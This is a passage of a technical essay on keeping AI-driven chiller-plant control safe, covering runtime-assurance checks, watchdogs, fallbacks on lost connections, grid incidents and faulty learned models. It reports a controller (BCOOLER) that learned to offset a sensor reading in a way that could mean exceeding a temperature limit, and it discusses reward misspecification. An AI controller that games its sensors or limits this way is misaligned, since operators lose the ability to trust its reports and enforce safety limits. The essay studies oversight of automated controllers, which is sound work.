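The Trane trials also had a switch that turned the whole service on or off. By default, the sequence of operations ran the plant. BCOOLER sent its commands once it was ready, but the plant did not act on them until the BMS operator enabled AI control.

Luo and colleagues report that control returned automatically to the local rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or if a bug or conflicting limits kept it from producing a command. BCOOLER's developers and Trane, which supplied the BMS, could also end AI control by hand if they were uncomfortable with the commands. After a manual stop, only Trane could turn AI control back on.

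*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes latched switches from unlatched ones. An unlatched switch returns control to the main controller as soon as the plant is back within its limits, which usually happens quite quickly under the backup. The faulty controller then causes the same trouble again, and on a chiller plant each round can mean another start for a large machine. A latched switch avoids this by keeping the plant on its old rules until somebody has looked into the problem, but the plant loses some savings in the meantime.

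The exits also helped with diagnosis. The developers discovered some faults in the incoming data only after they noticed that the plant had switched away from BCOOLER and investigated why.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

A value can be within every fixed limit and still put the plant in a state the backup can't recover it from. Lui Sha and colleagues designed the Simplex architecture to prevent this. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers found better setpoints and a better process sequence, and proved them on a pilot plant. The factory never adopted them because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production completely, and the line manager didn't want to try again.

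Simplex pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers trust. The complex controller runs the plant for as long as the simple one could still take over and keep it safe, so the site doesn't have to judge whether a command is good. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) proposes rejecting any command that might lead to instability and accepting the rest. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight software is new and sophisticated, and the secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

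Similar designs go by the general name of runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues separate the states that the limits allow from the smaller set of states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no braking can save it. A state is safe only if the backup, starting from there, would keep the plant within its limits from then on. The check has two steps:

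1. Predict the state $x'$ that the plant would reach by the next decision if it carried out the command.
2. Accept the command if $x'$ is a safe state. Otherwise give control to the backup.

If the plant starts in a safe state and the predictions are right, it stays within the safe states however bad the commands are. Engineers can work out the safe states in advance, or the site can simulate the backup's response each time a command arrives. Simulation works better for a complicated plant, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

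The backup can be much less efficient than the service it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to learned controllers, notes that the backup only has to maintain or restore safety. A sequence of operations that uses 10% more electricity is acceptable if it keeps the water cold.

The original design requires engineers to verify the backup in advance, which would be difficult for a typical sequence of operations. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace this verification. In one case study, neural networks prevent collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft even though they sometimes produce unsafe commands. In such systems, the backup proposes a complete plan for reaching safety and the checker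 tests it. If a new plan fails, the system follows the last one that passed.

That still requires a good model of the plant, and BCOOLER's developers had no accurate simulator of theirs. For most chiller plants, a cruder check that assumes a worst-case rate of warming is probably more practical. Either check also has to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating-system fault crashes the checker or the backup, the guarantee no longer holds.

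### A Simplex check on the example plant

According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common shortcut is to multiply the fastest rate at which the plant's state can change by the time between decisions, and keep that distance from the edge of the safe states. For example, the water in the plant with 100 cubic metres of water and a 1 MW heat load warms by about 0.143°C a minute without cooling. Suppose the water must stay at or below 9.0°C, the site decides every five minutes whether to accept a command, and the backup needs eight minutes to stop the warming once it takes over.

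In the worst case, the command stops all cooling just after the site accepts it. The water then warms for five minutes before the next decision and for eight more while the backup gets going:

$$T_{\text{worst}} = T + 0.143 \times (5 + 8) \approx T + 1.86$$

With the water at 7.0°C, the worst case is about 8.9°C and the command passes. At 7.3°C, the worst case is about 9.2°C and it fails. An ordinary range check would pass the command in both cases, since both water temperatures are far below 9.0°C.

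The site takes back control once the water warms past about 7.1°C, which is a serious restriction. The service could request a setpoint of 8°C while the water was still at 7.0°C, but the plant could never run at 8°C under remote control and would lose any savings from the warmer water. Better information or faster reactions would loosen the restriction.

| Assumption | Worst-case rise | Warmest water at which a command passes |
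|---|---|---|
| All cooling stops, decisions every 5 minutes | 1.86°C | 7.1°C |
| All cooling stops, but the site can cancel a command after 1 minute | 1.29°C | 7.7°C |
| The chillers are certain to keep removing 0.8 MW | 0.37°C | 8.6°C |

The second row requires no change to the remote service, which can keep sending commands every five minutes while the site monitors the water more often. The third row depends on knowing that no command can reduce cooling below 0.8 MW, for example because a local rule keeps one chiller running.

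The eight-minute figure also depends on the backup being free to act. In the earlier example, the command stops the second chiller. If the first can remove only 0.8 MW and the two-hour timer also applies to the local rules, the water warms from 7.0°C to 9.0°C in about 70 minutes, but the second chiller can't restart for another 50. The command has therefore prevented the backup from correcting it. It lacks what Hobbs and colleagues call viability, which requires an action to always leave a safe action available later. A site can protect viability by refusing to stop a chiller unless the others can carry the load for the full two hours, or by exempting the backup from the timer in an emergency.

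Too much caution reduces savings and also leads people to switch off protections that get in their way. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system on F-16 fighters that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a dive. Yet one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. If a plant's checks keep rejecting harmless commands, its operators might similarly loosen the limits until the rejections stop.

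### What the checks miss

A site can check a command only against limits that somebody has written down. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers could easily tell whether a given situation broke a rule, but struggled to list all the rules in advance. Limits that were too strict showed up during the trials, for example when the sequence of operations did things that BCOOLER was not allowed to do, but a missing limit may go unnoticed until a command breaks it.

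Faulty sensors can defeat even a well-designed check. At one of the Trane sites, the sensors in the chillers read 2°F (1.1°C) higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, although the water temperature was nearly the same. The supply water had to stay at or below 45°F, and BCOOLER learned to set the chillers to 47°F so that the supply sensor read 45°F. Luo and colleagues consider this a clever correction, which it was if the supply sensor was right. If that sensor was the faulty one, the water was at 47°F and every check based on the sensor passed anyway.

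An error of that size would exceed the margin in the example plant. If the sensor reads 7.0°C when the water is actually 8.1°C, the site accepts the command, and the worst case is about 10.0°C instead of 8.9°C.

A frozen sensor is worse, because a reading stuck at 7.0°C will pass the check however warm the water gets. Kamel and colleagues report that frozen readings were the most common sensor failure at Pomona. They also found a chiller whose inlet and outlet sensors had swapped labels, which they noticed because the water seemed to leave the chiller warmer than it entered. Luo and colleagues found sensors that used different units from the limits. If the limit is 45°F and the sensor reports 7°C, the check compares 7 with 45 and will never stop a command.

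Hobbs and colleagues recommend a separate monitor for stale or failed signals, and comparing related sensors would catch some of the faults it misses. The site should also confirm that the equipment responded, because a correct command does nothing if the valve is stuck. Of almost 260 repair orders in the Pomona project, 55% were for faulty actuators, the devices that move valves and dampers.

Finally, a series of commands can do harm even if each one is acceptable. Under a limit of 0.5°C per command, a service could switch the setpoint between 7.0°C and 7.5°C in every cycle, 288 times a day, and keep the valves moving the whole time. The two-hour rule would still allow a chiller to start or stop 12 times a day. A Simplex check prevents a series from overheating the water, because each accepted command has to leave the plant in a safe state. It doesn't account for wear unless the model includes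 it.

To catch such patterns, the site has to keep a record of past commands and limit totals, such as starts per day. Some totals build up slowly. The Trane sites had to balance their chillers' running hours over several weeks, and BCOOLER's developers did not let it control the order in which chillers started and stopped, because the effects were too slow for its model to predict.

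## What the plant does when the connection is lost

The site can check only the commands it receives, and none arrive when the connection to the remote service fails. The plant keeps using the last commands it accepted. This is usually harmless at first, because the chillers and pumps are still running and the setpoints suited the plant a few minutes ago. The risk grows as the weather and the load change.

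The site must also distinguish a failed connection from a service that has nothing new to send. The service therefore sends a heartbeat, a short signal that repeats at regular intervals whether or not the commands have changed. An on-site timer, called a watchdog, restarts with each heartbeat and triggers the fallback if it runs out.

### From the last heartbeat to the fallback

Endel, Marik and Sharma (2021), in *Building Supervisory Control System Having Safety Features*, describe how this could work for a cloud service that controls a building's heating and cooling. Their document is a Honeywell patent application, so it is evidence of a design and not of how well any plant ran. In their example:

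1. Every five minutes, the service writes a 1 to a timer in the BMS, which restarts the timer.
2. If 15 minutes pass without a new 1, the timer runs out and its output changes from 1 to 0.
3. The 0 goes to a selector that has one output for each setting the service controls. The selector changes all of its outputs to 0.
4. Each output operates a switch between two values, the service's setpoint and the one from the original control strategy. A 0 selects the original.
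5. The local controllers receive the original setpoints and carry on working as before.

One timer operates all the switches, so every setting returns to the old rules at the same time. This prevents the old rules from choosing the pumps while the service's last water temperature stays in force. The design also notifies staff by ticket, email or phone. Without an alert, the site might lose its savings for weeks before anyone noticed, because a plant running on its old rules can look normal.

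The watchdog has to run on site, and its location determines which failures it can detect. A watchdog in the gateway that connects the building to the internet would miss a broken wire between the gateway and a chiller's controller. At Pomona College, engineers added the return logic to each controller, so the same few lines of code covered both a lost internet connection and a broken wire. This was useful because Kamel and colleagues ran into wiring faults and frozen controllers when they first turned on cloud control. They paused it each time until they had found and repaired the problem.

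### Holding a setpoint and holding a valve position

Until the watchdog runs out, the plant holds its last command. How safe that is depends on what the command controls.

If the example plant's water can warm by 5 K before the servers are at risk, the earlier heat balance gives about 35 minutes to respond to a total loss of cooling at a load of 1 MW. A shortfall of 10%, or 0.1 MW, leaves about 5.8 hours.

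Suppose the connection fails while the load is 0.9 MW, and the load then rises to 1 MW. If the last command was a chilled-water setpoint of 7°C, the local loop measures the slightly warmer water and makes the chiller work harder. The water stays near 7°C as long as the running machines have spare capacity. If the service had instead been setting valve positions and motor speeds directly, the equipment would keep removing about 0.9 MW. Nothing would correct the 0.1 MW shortfall, and the plant would use up its 5 K in 5.8 hours.

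Holding the number of running chillers or pumps fixed falls between the two. The loop can raise the output of the machines that are running, but it can't start another one. If the one running chiller can remove at most 0.8 MW, a load of 1 MW creates a shortfall of 0.2 MW, which leaves about 2.9 hours. Five of BCOOLER's 12 settings were machine counts, so a remote service that sends only supervisory commands can still leave a plant short of cooling if the site holds those commands for too long.

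Even a held temperature setpoint can become unsuitable. Suppose the service set 11°C for a mild night with a load of 0.7 MW. With the earlier example's flow of 48 kg a second and highest return temperature of 15°C, the coils can absorb about 0.8 MW at that setpoint. When the load reaches 1 MW the next day, the local loop may still hold the water at 11°C, but about 0.2 MW of heat stays in the rooms.

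### Choosing the timeout

A short timeout returns the plant to its local rules while the last command is still recent, but a brief network fault can trigger it. A longer timeout isn't triggered by brief faults, but it leaves the plant running on an old command for longer.

Suppose the network loses each heartbeat independently with probability $p$, and the watchdog times out after $n$ missing heartbeats in a row. A heartbeat every five minutes means 288 a day, so there are roughly $288\,p^n$ false alarms a day. The table uses $p = 1\%$ and shows how much the example plant's water would warm during the timeout.

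| Missing heartbeats | Timeout | False alarms | Warming with no cooling | Warming with a 10% shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | About 3 a day | 0.7 K | 0.07 K |
| 2 | 10 minutes | One in 5 weeks | 1.4 K | 0.14 K |
| 3 | 15 minutes | One in 9 or 10 years | 2.1 K | 0.21 K |
| 6 | 30 minutes | Almost none | 4.3 K | 0.43 K |

Waiting for a second and third missing heartbeat removes nearly all the false alarms in this model. It removes fewer on real networks, because losses come in clusters. A router that takes 12 minutes to restart can stop two or three heartbeats in a row, so a site should check how long its past outages lasted before choosing a timeout.

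The timeout also has to leave time for the fallback to work. If the local rules need eight minutes to stop the warming, as in the Simplex example, a 15-minute timeout means the warming stops after 23 of the 35 minutes available following a total loss of cooling. With a 30-minute timeout it would stop after 38 minutes, which is too late. With only 2 K of margin, as in the Simplex example, the plant would have 14 minutes, and even the 15-minute timeout would be too long.

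These cases are pessimistic because a lost connection doesn't stop a chiller by itself. The cooling would have to fail at the same time, or the last command would have to be very bad. A site can guard against both with a second trigger that responds to water temperature, regardless of the heartbeat. The Honeywell design has a similar mechanism, running partly in the building, in which fixed rules adjust the relevant setpoints when a measurement crosses a hard limit. A site with such a trigger can tolerate a longer timeout.

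A heartbeat also shows only that the part of the service sending it is working. The program that computes setpoints could crash while another program keeps writing a 1 every five minutes. Endel and colleagues partly address this by returning the building to its original strategy if the optimization fails several times in a row, but that check runs in the cloud. An expiry time in each command would give the site its own protection.

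### Four responses to a lost connection

After the watchdog times out, the site can hold the last command, return to the sequence of operations, move to a fixed safe value, or follow a plan the service sent in advance.

Holding is the easiest to build, and equipment makers often offer it as an option. A network module from Festo, an industrial automation company, has a switch that sets whether its outputs reset or stay as they were when the heartbeat times out. If an output controls a cooling valve that opens when it receives a signal, a reset would mean no cooling, so holding would be safer. For a heater, resetting might be safer.

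Controllers also often hold the last values as a first stage before switching to another fallback. meteocontrol's *blue'Log XM/XC* describes a controller for solar plants and batteries that keeps using the last values when it loses contact with its meter. The user sets how long it does this, five seconds in one example. The controller then sends either a default value or the last correction it calculated. The Honeywell design likewise holds the service's setpoints for up to 15 minutes before the original strategy takes over.

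The sequence of operations is the best fallback for most chiller plants that still have one. It reads the local sensors and can start another chiller when the load rises, which a held command can't do. It also depends on more working parts than a held command does, including the sensors, the program and the building's network.

With a fixed safe value, the site does not need a program to interpret the weather. It could set the chilled water to 7°C and run a fixed number of pumps. Electric-car chargers use the same approach. Bender's charge controllers let the installer enter a failsafe power that applies if the charger loses contact with the building's energy manager. For a cooling plant, it is hard to find a value that is safe in all seasons. If the designer chooses settings for the hottest day of the year, the plant wastes energy on all other days.

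The stored plan is known in control research as packetized predictive control. At each step $k$, the service sends a packet of $N$ commands instead of one:

$$U_k = (u_{k|k},\ u_{k+1|k},\ \dots,\ u_{k+N-1|k})$$

Here $u_{k+1|k}$ is the command for step $k+1$, computed at step $k$. The site stores the packet and uses the first command. Each new packet replaces the old one. If no new packet arrives, the site uses the remaining commands in order until they run out after $N$ steps. It then needs one of the other three responses.

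A stored plan lets the plant respond to expected changes, such as a load that rises every morning at eight, but not to anything the service failed to predict. BCOOLER would have gained little from a stored plan, because covering a two-hour outage at five-minute intervals takes 24 commands and its networks predicted only far enough ahead to support about three.

| Response | What the site needs | Response to a changing load | Main weakness |
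|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | A memory of the command | Only through local loops | The command gets older |
| Return to the sequence of operations | Working rules and sensors | Yes | More parts that can fail |
| Move to a fixed safe value | One stored value per setting | Only through local loops | Wasteful, and hard to choose |
| Follow a stored plan | Room for the plan and a clock | Only changes the service predicted | The plan runs out |

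A site can combine these. A chiller plant with a complete sequence of operations could sensibly hold the setpoints for a few minutes, then return to the rules, and use the fixed values only if the rules fail too.

### Old commands and old readings

In a BACnet building, the watchdog also has to clear the service's entry in the priority array for every setting the service controls. Otherwise, the last entry keeps overriding the local rules after the link fails, because the service can no longer reach the site to release it. If the watchdog's program leaves out the number of condenser-water pumps, the local rules will run the whole plant except those pumps.

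Old readings can cause problems even while the link appears healthy. Many of Pomona's older controllers used a proprietary serial protocol, so a program copied their values to a newer BACnet controller that the cloud gateway could read. Kamel and colleagues warn that a bad wire or a stalled program could interrupt the copying and that staff had to monitor the readings constantly. The BACnet controller might keep supplying the last value it received, and if the gateway then adds the current time to that value, an hour-old temperature looks new.

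The gateway at Pomona also stored readings during an internet outage and uploaded them afterwards. This helps keep the records complete, but a service that sorts readings by arrival time could treat the backlog as the plant's current state. The device that takes each measurement should therefore timestamp it. A counter that goes up with each new measurement would also help, because a steady temperature is probably real if the counter is still rising, but not if it has stopped.

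A connection can also fail in only one direction. If commands still arrive but readings no longer leave the site, the heartbeats continue, so the watchdog timer never expires, and the service computes new setpoints from old data. If readings still leave the site but commands don't arrive, the vendor's staff may believe they are controlling a plant that has already returned to its local rules.

An acknowledgement confirms that a command reached the site only if it comes from the equipment or the controller next to it. The DER Integration API Technical Working Group's *CSIP-AUS Explainer* (2025), a guide to the Australian protocol for controlling rooftop solar and similar equipment, explains that the software receiving a network operator's command may run in a manufacturer's cloud and not at the customer's site. That software will then report the command as received even if it has no connection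 to the site.

The Honeywell design checks for commands that never take effect by comparing the service's setpoint with the one in use on site. A difference can trigger a warning and a return to the original strategy within about five minutes. A site that clamps commands would need an exception, because the two values can differ there even when everything is working properly.

### Smooth transfer and readmission

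When a new controller takes over, its output may be quite different from the old one's. A smooth transfer prevents this difference from causing a sudden jump in the equipment.

If the two controllers both move a valve directly, the new one should start from the valve's present position. A PID controller can do this by choosing the starting value of its accumulated term. Leaving out the rate-of-change term, that value is

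$$I_0 = u_{\text{last}} - K_p\,e$$

where $u_{\text{last}}$ is the last signal from the old controller and $K_p\,e$ is the new controller's response to the present gap. If the valve is 60% open and the present gap calls for 10%, the accumulated term starts at 50%, and the valve doesn't move at the moment of transfer.

When a remote service sends setpoints, the local loops stay in place and the jump happens in the setpoint. Suppose the service had been running the example plant at 9°C and the rules set it to 7°C. Cooling 100 cubic metres of water by 2 K means removing about 840 MJ. Removing it in 20 minutes takes 0.7 MW on top of the normal 1 MW, which could easily start another chiller. Over two hours, it takes about 0.12 MW extra. A slow change is clearly better if the plant is in no danger, but if the water is already near its limit, the site should accept the jump and cool the water quickly.

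The rules also need to start from the machines that are actually running. If the sequence of operations last ran the plant with one chiller and the service has since started a second, a program that relies on its old record could shut the second one down unnecessarily.

Returning to remote control needs as much care as leaving it, because the restored link may fail again and the service's data on the plant is out of date. A cautious site would wait until the link had stayed up for a set time and discard any commands that queued during the outage. It would then let the service read the plant's current state before accepting new commands, which would go through the usual admission check.

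Without a waiting time, a poor connection can switch the plant between cloud and local control all day. If the link fails for 20 minutes in every hour and the timeout is 15 minutes, the plant switches 48 times a day. Bender's charge controllers limit this with a minimum time in the failsafe state. On a chiller plant, a minimum of two hours would match the timer on BCOOLER's chillers and allow at most 12 fallbacks a day. That is still a lot, so it would be reasonable to keep the plant on its local rules after the second or third fallback until somebody has repaired the link.

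### Australia's limits for rooftop solar

Australian rules for rooftop solar prescribe much of this behavior in detail. Network operators send each participating site a limit on how much power it may export and adjust it as network conditions change. They send these limits using CSIP-AUS, a version of the international standard IEEE 2030.5. According to Ausgrid's *NSW ACT Utility interconnection handbook*, Standards Australia has included CSIP-AUS in the technical specification SA TS 5573 since July 2025.

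Each site has a current limit, a schedule of later limits and a default limit. The values below come from the DER Integration API Technical Working Group and, for South Australia, from SA Power Networks' *TS129 Small EG Connections Technical Requirements* (2025).

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| How often the site asks for new limits | Every 5 minutes, unless the operator sets another rate |
| Scheduled limits the site must be able to store | At least 24 |
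| Flexible export limit in South Australia | Up to 10 kW per phase |
| Fixed limit that applies without a connection | 0 or 1.5 kW per phase |
| Standard rate of change toward the default | 0.278% of rated power per second |

When the connection fails, the site first works through its stored limits, which serve as a simple plan. Twenty-four five-minute limits would last two hours, and 24 half-hour limits would last twelve. The site then moves to its default limit or, if the operator hasn't set one, to the fixed limit in its connection agreement. It must make this change gradually. At the standard rate, a 10 kW system takes about five minutes to go from a 10 kW limit to 1.5 kW.

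The gradual change matters because one internet outage can affect thousands of homes. If 10,000 such systems each cut their exports by 8.5 kW at the same moment, the network would lose 85 MW. The working group also advises operators to make their schedules approach the default toward the end, so that the last stored limit is close to it.

When the link returns, the site fetches the newest schedule and sends any readings it stored during the outage. After a disconnection from the electricity supply, the site's software deletes all its stored limits, goes to the default and requests new limits from the operator. This procedure is stricter because a stored plan is acceptable after a lost data link, but not after an event that may have changed the state of the network.

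The 1.5 kW default is cautious, and customers lose exports because of it. SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023) found that devices in a South Australian trial that ended in 2023 had an export limit of 10 kW, or their full capacity, 99.4% of the time on average. The network could therefore have accepted far more than 1.5 kW during almost any loss of connection. A household with a 10 kW system that uses none of its own power could lose 8.5 kWh of exports in one sunny hour. SA Power Networks makes the customer responsible for the internet connection and for maintaining the equipment.

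Programmers and testers need one exact rule for when the default should start, but official documents differ. The working group has the site finish its stored limits first. SA Power Networks' technical standard applies the fixed limit whenever the interface is unavailable, while the South Australian Department for Energy and Mining's *Dynamic Exports fact sheet* (2023) applies 1.5 kW if communications don't return in a reasonable time.

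Early tests may not have properly covered a lost connection. In the *Export Limitation Test Procedure*, the operator's server cancels the active limits and the inverter has to fall back from 10,000 W to 1,500 W. The inverter has to receive the cancellation, so the connection is working throughout that test. The Australian National University (ANU, 2025) reports that a test it wrote for a real loss of communication is now part of SA TS 5573.

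A cooling plant could adopt the order of these steps and the gradual change, but not the choice of default. Exporting less solar power is nearly always safe for the equipment and the network. Less cooling can endanger the servers, and excess cooling wastes energy, so a chiller plant has no setting as simple and safe as a low export limit. This is a good reason to keep the sequence of operations as the main fallback.

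### Enercon's wind turbines in 2022

The best records of long connection outages come from wind and solar plants that people supervised remotely, with no AI service choosing the setpoints. These records are evidence of how well complete local controls work without a link, but they don't test the switch from a learned controller to fixed rules.

On February 24, 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disrupted Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network. The German wind turbine manufacturer Enercon lost its normal remote connection to 5,800 turbines in central Europe with a total capacity of about 11 GW. The turbines could regulate themselves, and Enercon said in a statement that Evwind published that they stayed in operation and would run in automatic mode until the link returned. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) reported that Germany's cybersecurity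 agency expected no effect on grid stability.

Enercon's service staff could no longer monitor the turbines or reset them remotely after a fault, so a team had to travel to each faulty turbine. Enercon asked owners to report faults because its own system would not show them. Grid operators still had separate remote access and could reduce the turbines' output if the grid required it.

The repair took weeks. Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* reports that 677 wind farms were back online on March 22 and 618 were still cut off. By April 19, Enercon had reconnected more than 95% of the turbines, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption*. Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* explains that technicians replaced damaged hardware at the turbines or moved wind farms to mobile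 networks.

An outage of that length can also require many site visits. A turbine can run alone for a long time, but if it stops on a fault, someone has to go there to reset it. If each of the 5,800 turbines needed one reset a month (an invented rate), the company would have had to make more than 190 visits a day. A vendor that looks after many chiller plants with a small remote team could have the same problem. Even if every plant returned safely to its rules, the vendor might not have enough technicians to deal with the ordinary faults that followed.

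### Polish wind and solar sites in 2025

On December 29, 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, the sites lost communication with the operators of the local distribution grids. The operators could no longer control the sites remotely, but the sites kept producing electricity.

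The attack disabled the on-site devices that handled remote control at the substations connecting the farms to the grid. These substations usually have no staff. Utility Dive quotes CISA as saying that the attackers also destroyed data on local operator screens, so at some sites a technician who drove out to take over by hand might have found the screen out of service. A fallback that depended on the same devices as the remote connection would have failed too.

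Continued production is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the sites could have withstood anything the attackers tried. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk. It also concluded that the Polish power system would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped. A data center can't count on similar protection, because its servers depend on one particular cooling plant and no others can make up for its loss.

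The attackers also targeted a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. Heat kept flowing there, but for a different reason, since security software blocked the attack before it could do its intended damage. In August, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that a second heat and power plant had been a target in the same month as the first.

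## When the connection works but the commands are wrong

A watchdog can detect a lost link because the heartbeats stop, but a service with a faulty model keeps sending them on time. Its commands also arrive with valid signatures and values inside the allowed ranges, so checks at the site have to cover the commands' content and their effects on the plant.

Commands that waste electricity are harder to notice than commands that leave the plant short of cooling. A cooling shortage eventually raises a temperature that somebody measures, but wasteful commands may never break a limit. The waste can then go on for months unless somebody compares the plant's energy use with what it would have been under the local rules.

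### Models that misjudge their own commands

BCOOLER's early networks predicted energy use well, but their predictions barely depended on the setpoints. Commands from such a model would be close to arbitrary, because if all 100,000 candidates have almost the same predicted power, tiny random differences between the networks determine which one the service sends. The flaw could also disable the service's own temperature limits, because if the predicted supply temperature doesn't depend on the setpoint, nearly all candidates pass or nearly none do.

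*From Data to Valves* reports a worse version of the problem, in a system designed to control chilled-water valves in hotels. The system's first generation predicted the effect of a valve position by looking up the seven most similar moments in the building's records. Hot rooms had open valves in those records because the old controller opened the valves to cool them. On some units the lookup therefore associated an open valve with a hot room, and a controller trained on it could have learned to close the valve when the room needed cooling. On most units the valve position made no difference to the prediction. The developers added physical corrections unit by unit and eventually dropped the lookup.

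Even an accurate model produces bad commands if its reward is wrong. The same developers give no reward for using less energy than the target, because doing so would reward closing a valve while the room overheated.

### Changes in the plant and gaps in the data

A model that was accurate in spring can be wrong by autumn. Luo and colleagues explain that a chiller loses capacity over months or years as minerals, biofilm, dirt and corrosion build up on its heat exchangers. The capacity returns as soon as somebody cleans them.

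Suppose each chiller in the example plant could remove 0.8 MW when clean, and fouling has cut that to 0.72 MW. At a load of 0.78 MW, a service still using the 0.8 MW figure would turn the second chiller off. The 0.06 MW shortfall warms the water by about 0.5 K an hour, or 1 K by the time the two-hour timer lets the second chiller restart. The water warms by only 0.04 K between five-minute readings, which is easy to mistake for noise. After the chillers are cleaned, a service that has adapted to the fouling may run two where one would do, and the only symptom is a higher electricity bill.

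Changes to the site's software can have a similar effect. During the live trials, engineers made several changes to the program that turned BCOOLER's commands into equipment signals, so a command could have a different result from the one in the training data.

When readings are missing, the service has to substitute other values, which may be wrong. BCOOLER filled short gaps with earlier values. In the example plant, a water temperature reading that is ten minutes old is 1.4 K too low after a total loss of cooling. The hotel system fills a gap with the average of the same unit's readings at that time of day over roughly three days. This works better for readings that follow a daily pattern, but the average is misleading when something unusual is happening.

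A model that learns continuously can also learn the wrong thing from a bad reading. *From Data to Valves* puts five checks between a reading and its forecasting model. They handle missing and impossible values, and limit how much any model parameter can change in one cycle, however large the error. Readings from a slowly drifting sensor would probably pass all five checks, because each reading is plausible.

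### The 2°F sensor error

At the Trane site where the chillers' sensors read 2°F higher than the supply sensor, BCOOLER set the chillers to 47°F to bring the supply reading up to its 45°F limit. If the supply sensor was right, the plant stopped making water 2°F colder than necessary, and nobody had to wait for a technician. If the supply sensor was wrong, BCOOLER was saving energy by exceeding the limit. The model could not distinguish these cases because its reward and limits were the same in both.

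The site can detect the disagreement when only one chiller is running, because all the water in the shared pipe then comes from that chiller and the two sensors should nearly agree. Luo and colleagues plotted one sensor's readings against the other's for those periods and found offsets that changed over time. Somebody has to measure the water with a third thermometer to learn which sensor is at fault.

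The compensation also becomes an error when someone repairs the sensor. If a technician corrects the chillers' sensors by 2°F, a setpoint of 47°F then produces water at 47°F. BCOOLER retrained every day on all the data collected so far. With a month of earlier records, the first day after the repair would make up only about 3% of the training data, so the model could keep sending 47°F for some time.

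It would be safer to run the plant on its local rules during a calibration and to tell the vendor which records no longer apply. The site should also treat a lasting gap between the chillers' setpoints and the supply temperature as a reason to order a repair, even if the plant is running well.

### Limits that leave no permitted command

Some of BCOOLER's limits depended on values that the facility managers chose, and certain combinations ruled out every candidate. One of the more complicated limits that Luo and colleagues report can be read as a sliding target for a temperature. The target falls from a higher value to a lower one as another reading rises. The limit is 3 degrees above the target, but never above a separate cap:

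$$T_{\text{limit}} = \min(T_{\text{target}} + 3,\ T_{\text{cap}})$$

Suppose the other reading is the outdoor temperature, and the target for the supply water falls from 48°F to 42°F as the weather warms from 50°F to 80°F, with the cap at 47°F. On a 65°F day, the target is 45°F and the limit is 47°F. On an 80°F day, the target is 42°F and the limit is 45°F. A manager then forbids chiller setpoints below 46°F. A setpoint of 46°F satisfies both rules on the mild day, but no setpoint satisfies both on the hot day, because the water must be at least 46°F and at most 45°F. Each rule looks reasonable alone, and a test in mild weather would not reveal the conflict.

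The margin that BCOOLER added for uncertainty can have the same effect. On the mild day, a prediction of 46°F passes with a spread of 0.5°F but fails with a spread of 1.5°F. Unfamiliar conditions can therefore leave the service without a command even if the limits are compatible.

### Ways to detect bad commands

The methods below run at different times and places, and each has a blind spot.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
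|---|---|---|
| Spread of predictions across several networks | Situations that are rare in the training data | Errors that all the networks share, such as those from a drifting sensor |
| Measured limit violations | Any error that pushes a reading past a limit | Wasted energy, and faults in the sensor that does the measuring |
| Tests against known physics before release | Models that ignore or reverse the effect of a setting | Relationships nobody wrote a test for, and later changes in the plant |
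| Comparison with the local rules | Unusual commands, and limits that are too strict | Faults that affect both, such as a shared sensor |
| Staged updates with rollback | Faults that a new model introduces | Faults that the old model has too |

BCOOLER's developers built their physics tests from a few dozen relationships, such as how power use should change when the plant runs one chiller instead of two at low load. They combined the results into one score:

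$$\text{score} = \operatorname*{mean}_{r}\left[\operatorname*{mean}_{d}\ \frac{|\text{predicted change} - \text{expected change}|}{n_r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is a relationship, $d$ is a data point and $n_r$ puts the different relationships on a common scale. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to release a new model. The developers sometimes accepted a model with a larger ordinary prediction error because it scored better on the tests.

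An average can hide one serious failure, though. With 30 relationships, an error of 3 on one adds only 0.1 to the score. A relationship that protects the equipment or the servers should have its own pass mark.

A simulator allows broader tests. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* uses a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a real data center, to train cooling controllers and examine their behavior before installation. BCOOLER's developers had no such simulator. Even a twin would reveal only the faults that its simulated physics can reproduce.

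The service's commands are easy to compare with the local rules, because the sequence of operations is still on site and can keep calculating what it would do. BCOOLER's developers made this comparison regularly. A disagreement doesn't prove that the command is wrong, since the savings come from departing from the local rules. The direction of the disagreement is more informative. *From Data to Valves* measures how often the learned controller differs in the physically correct direction, among cases where its valve opening is at least five percentage points away from that of the building's own controller. A chiller plant could similarly raise an alarm if the service commands less cooling than the rules would while the water is already warming.

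### Why the trials ended AI control automatically

In the Trane trials, the plant returned to its local rules if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or could not produce a command.

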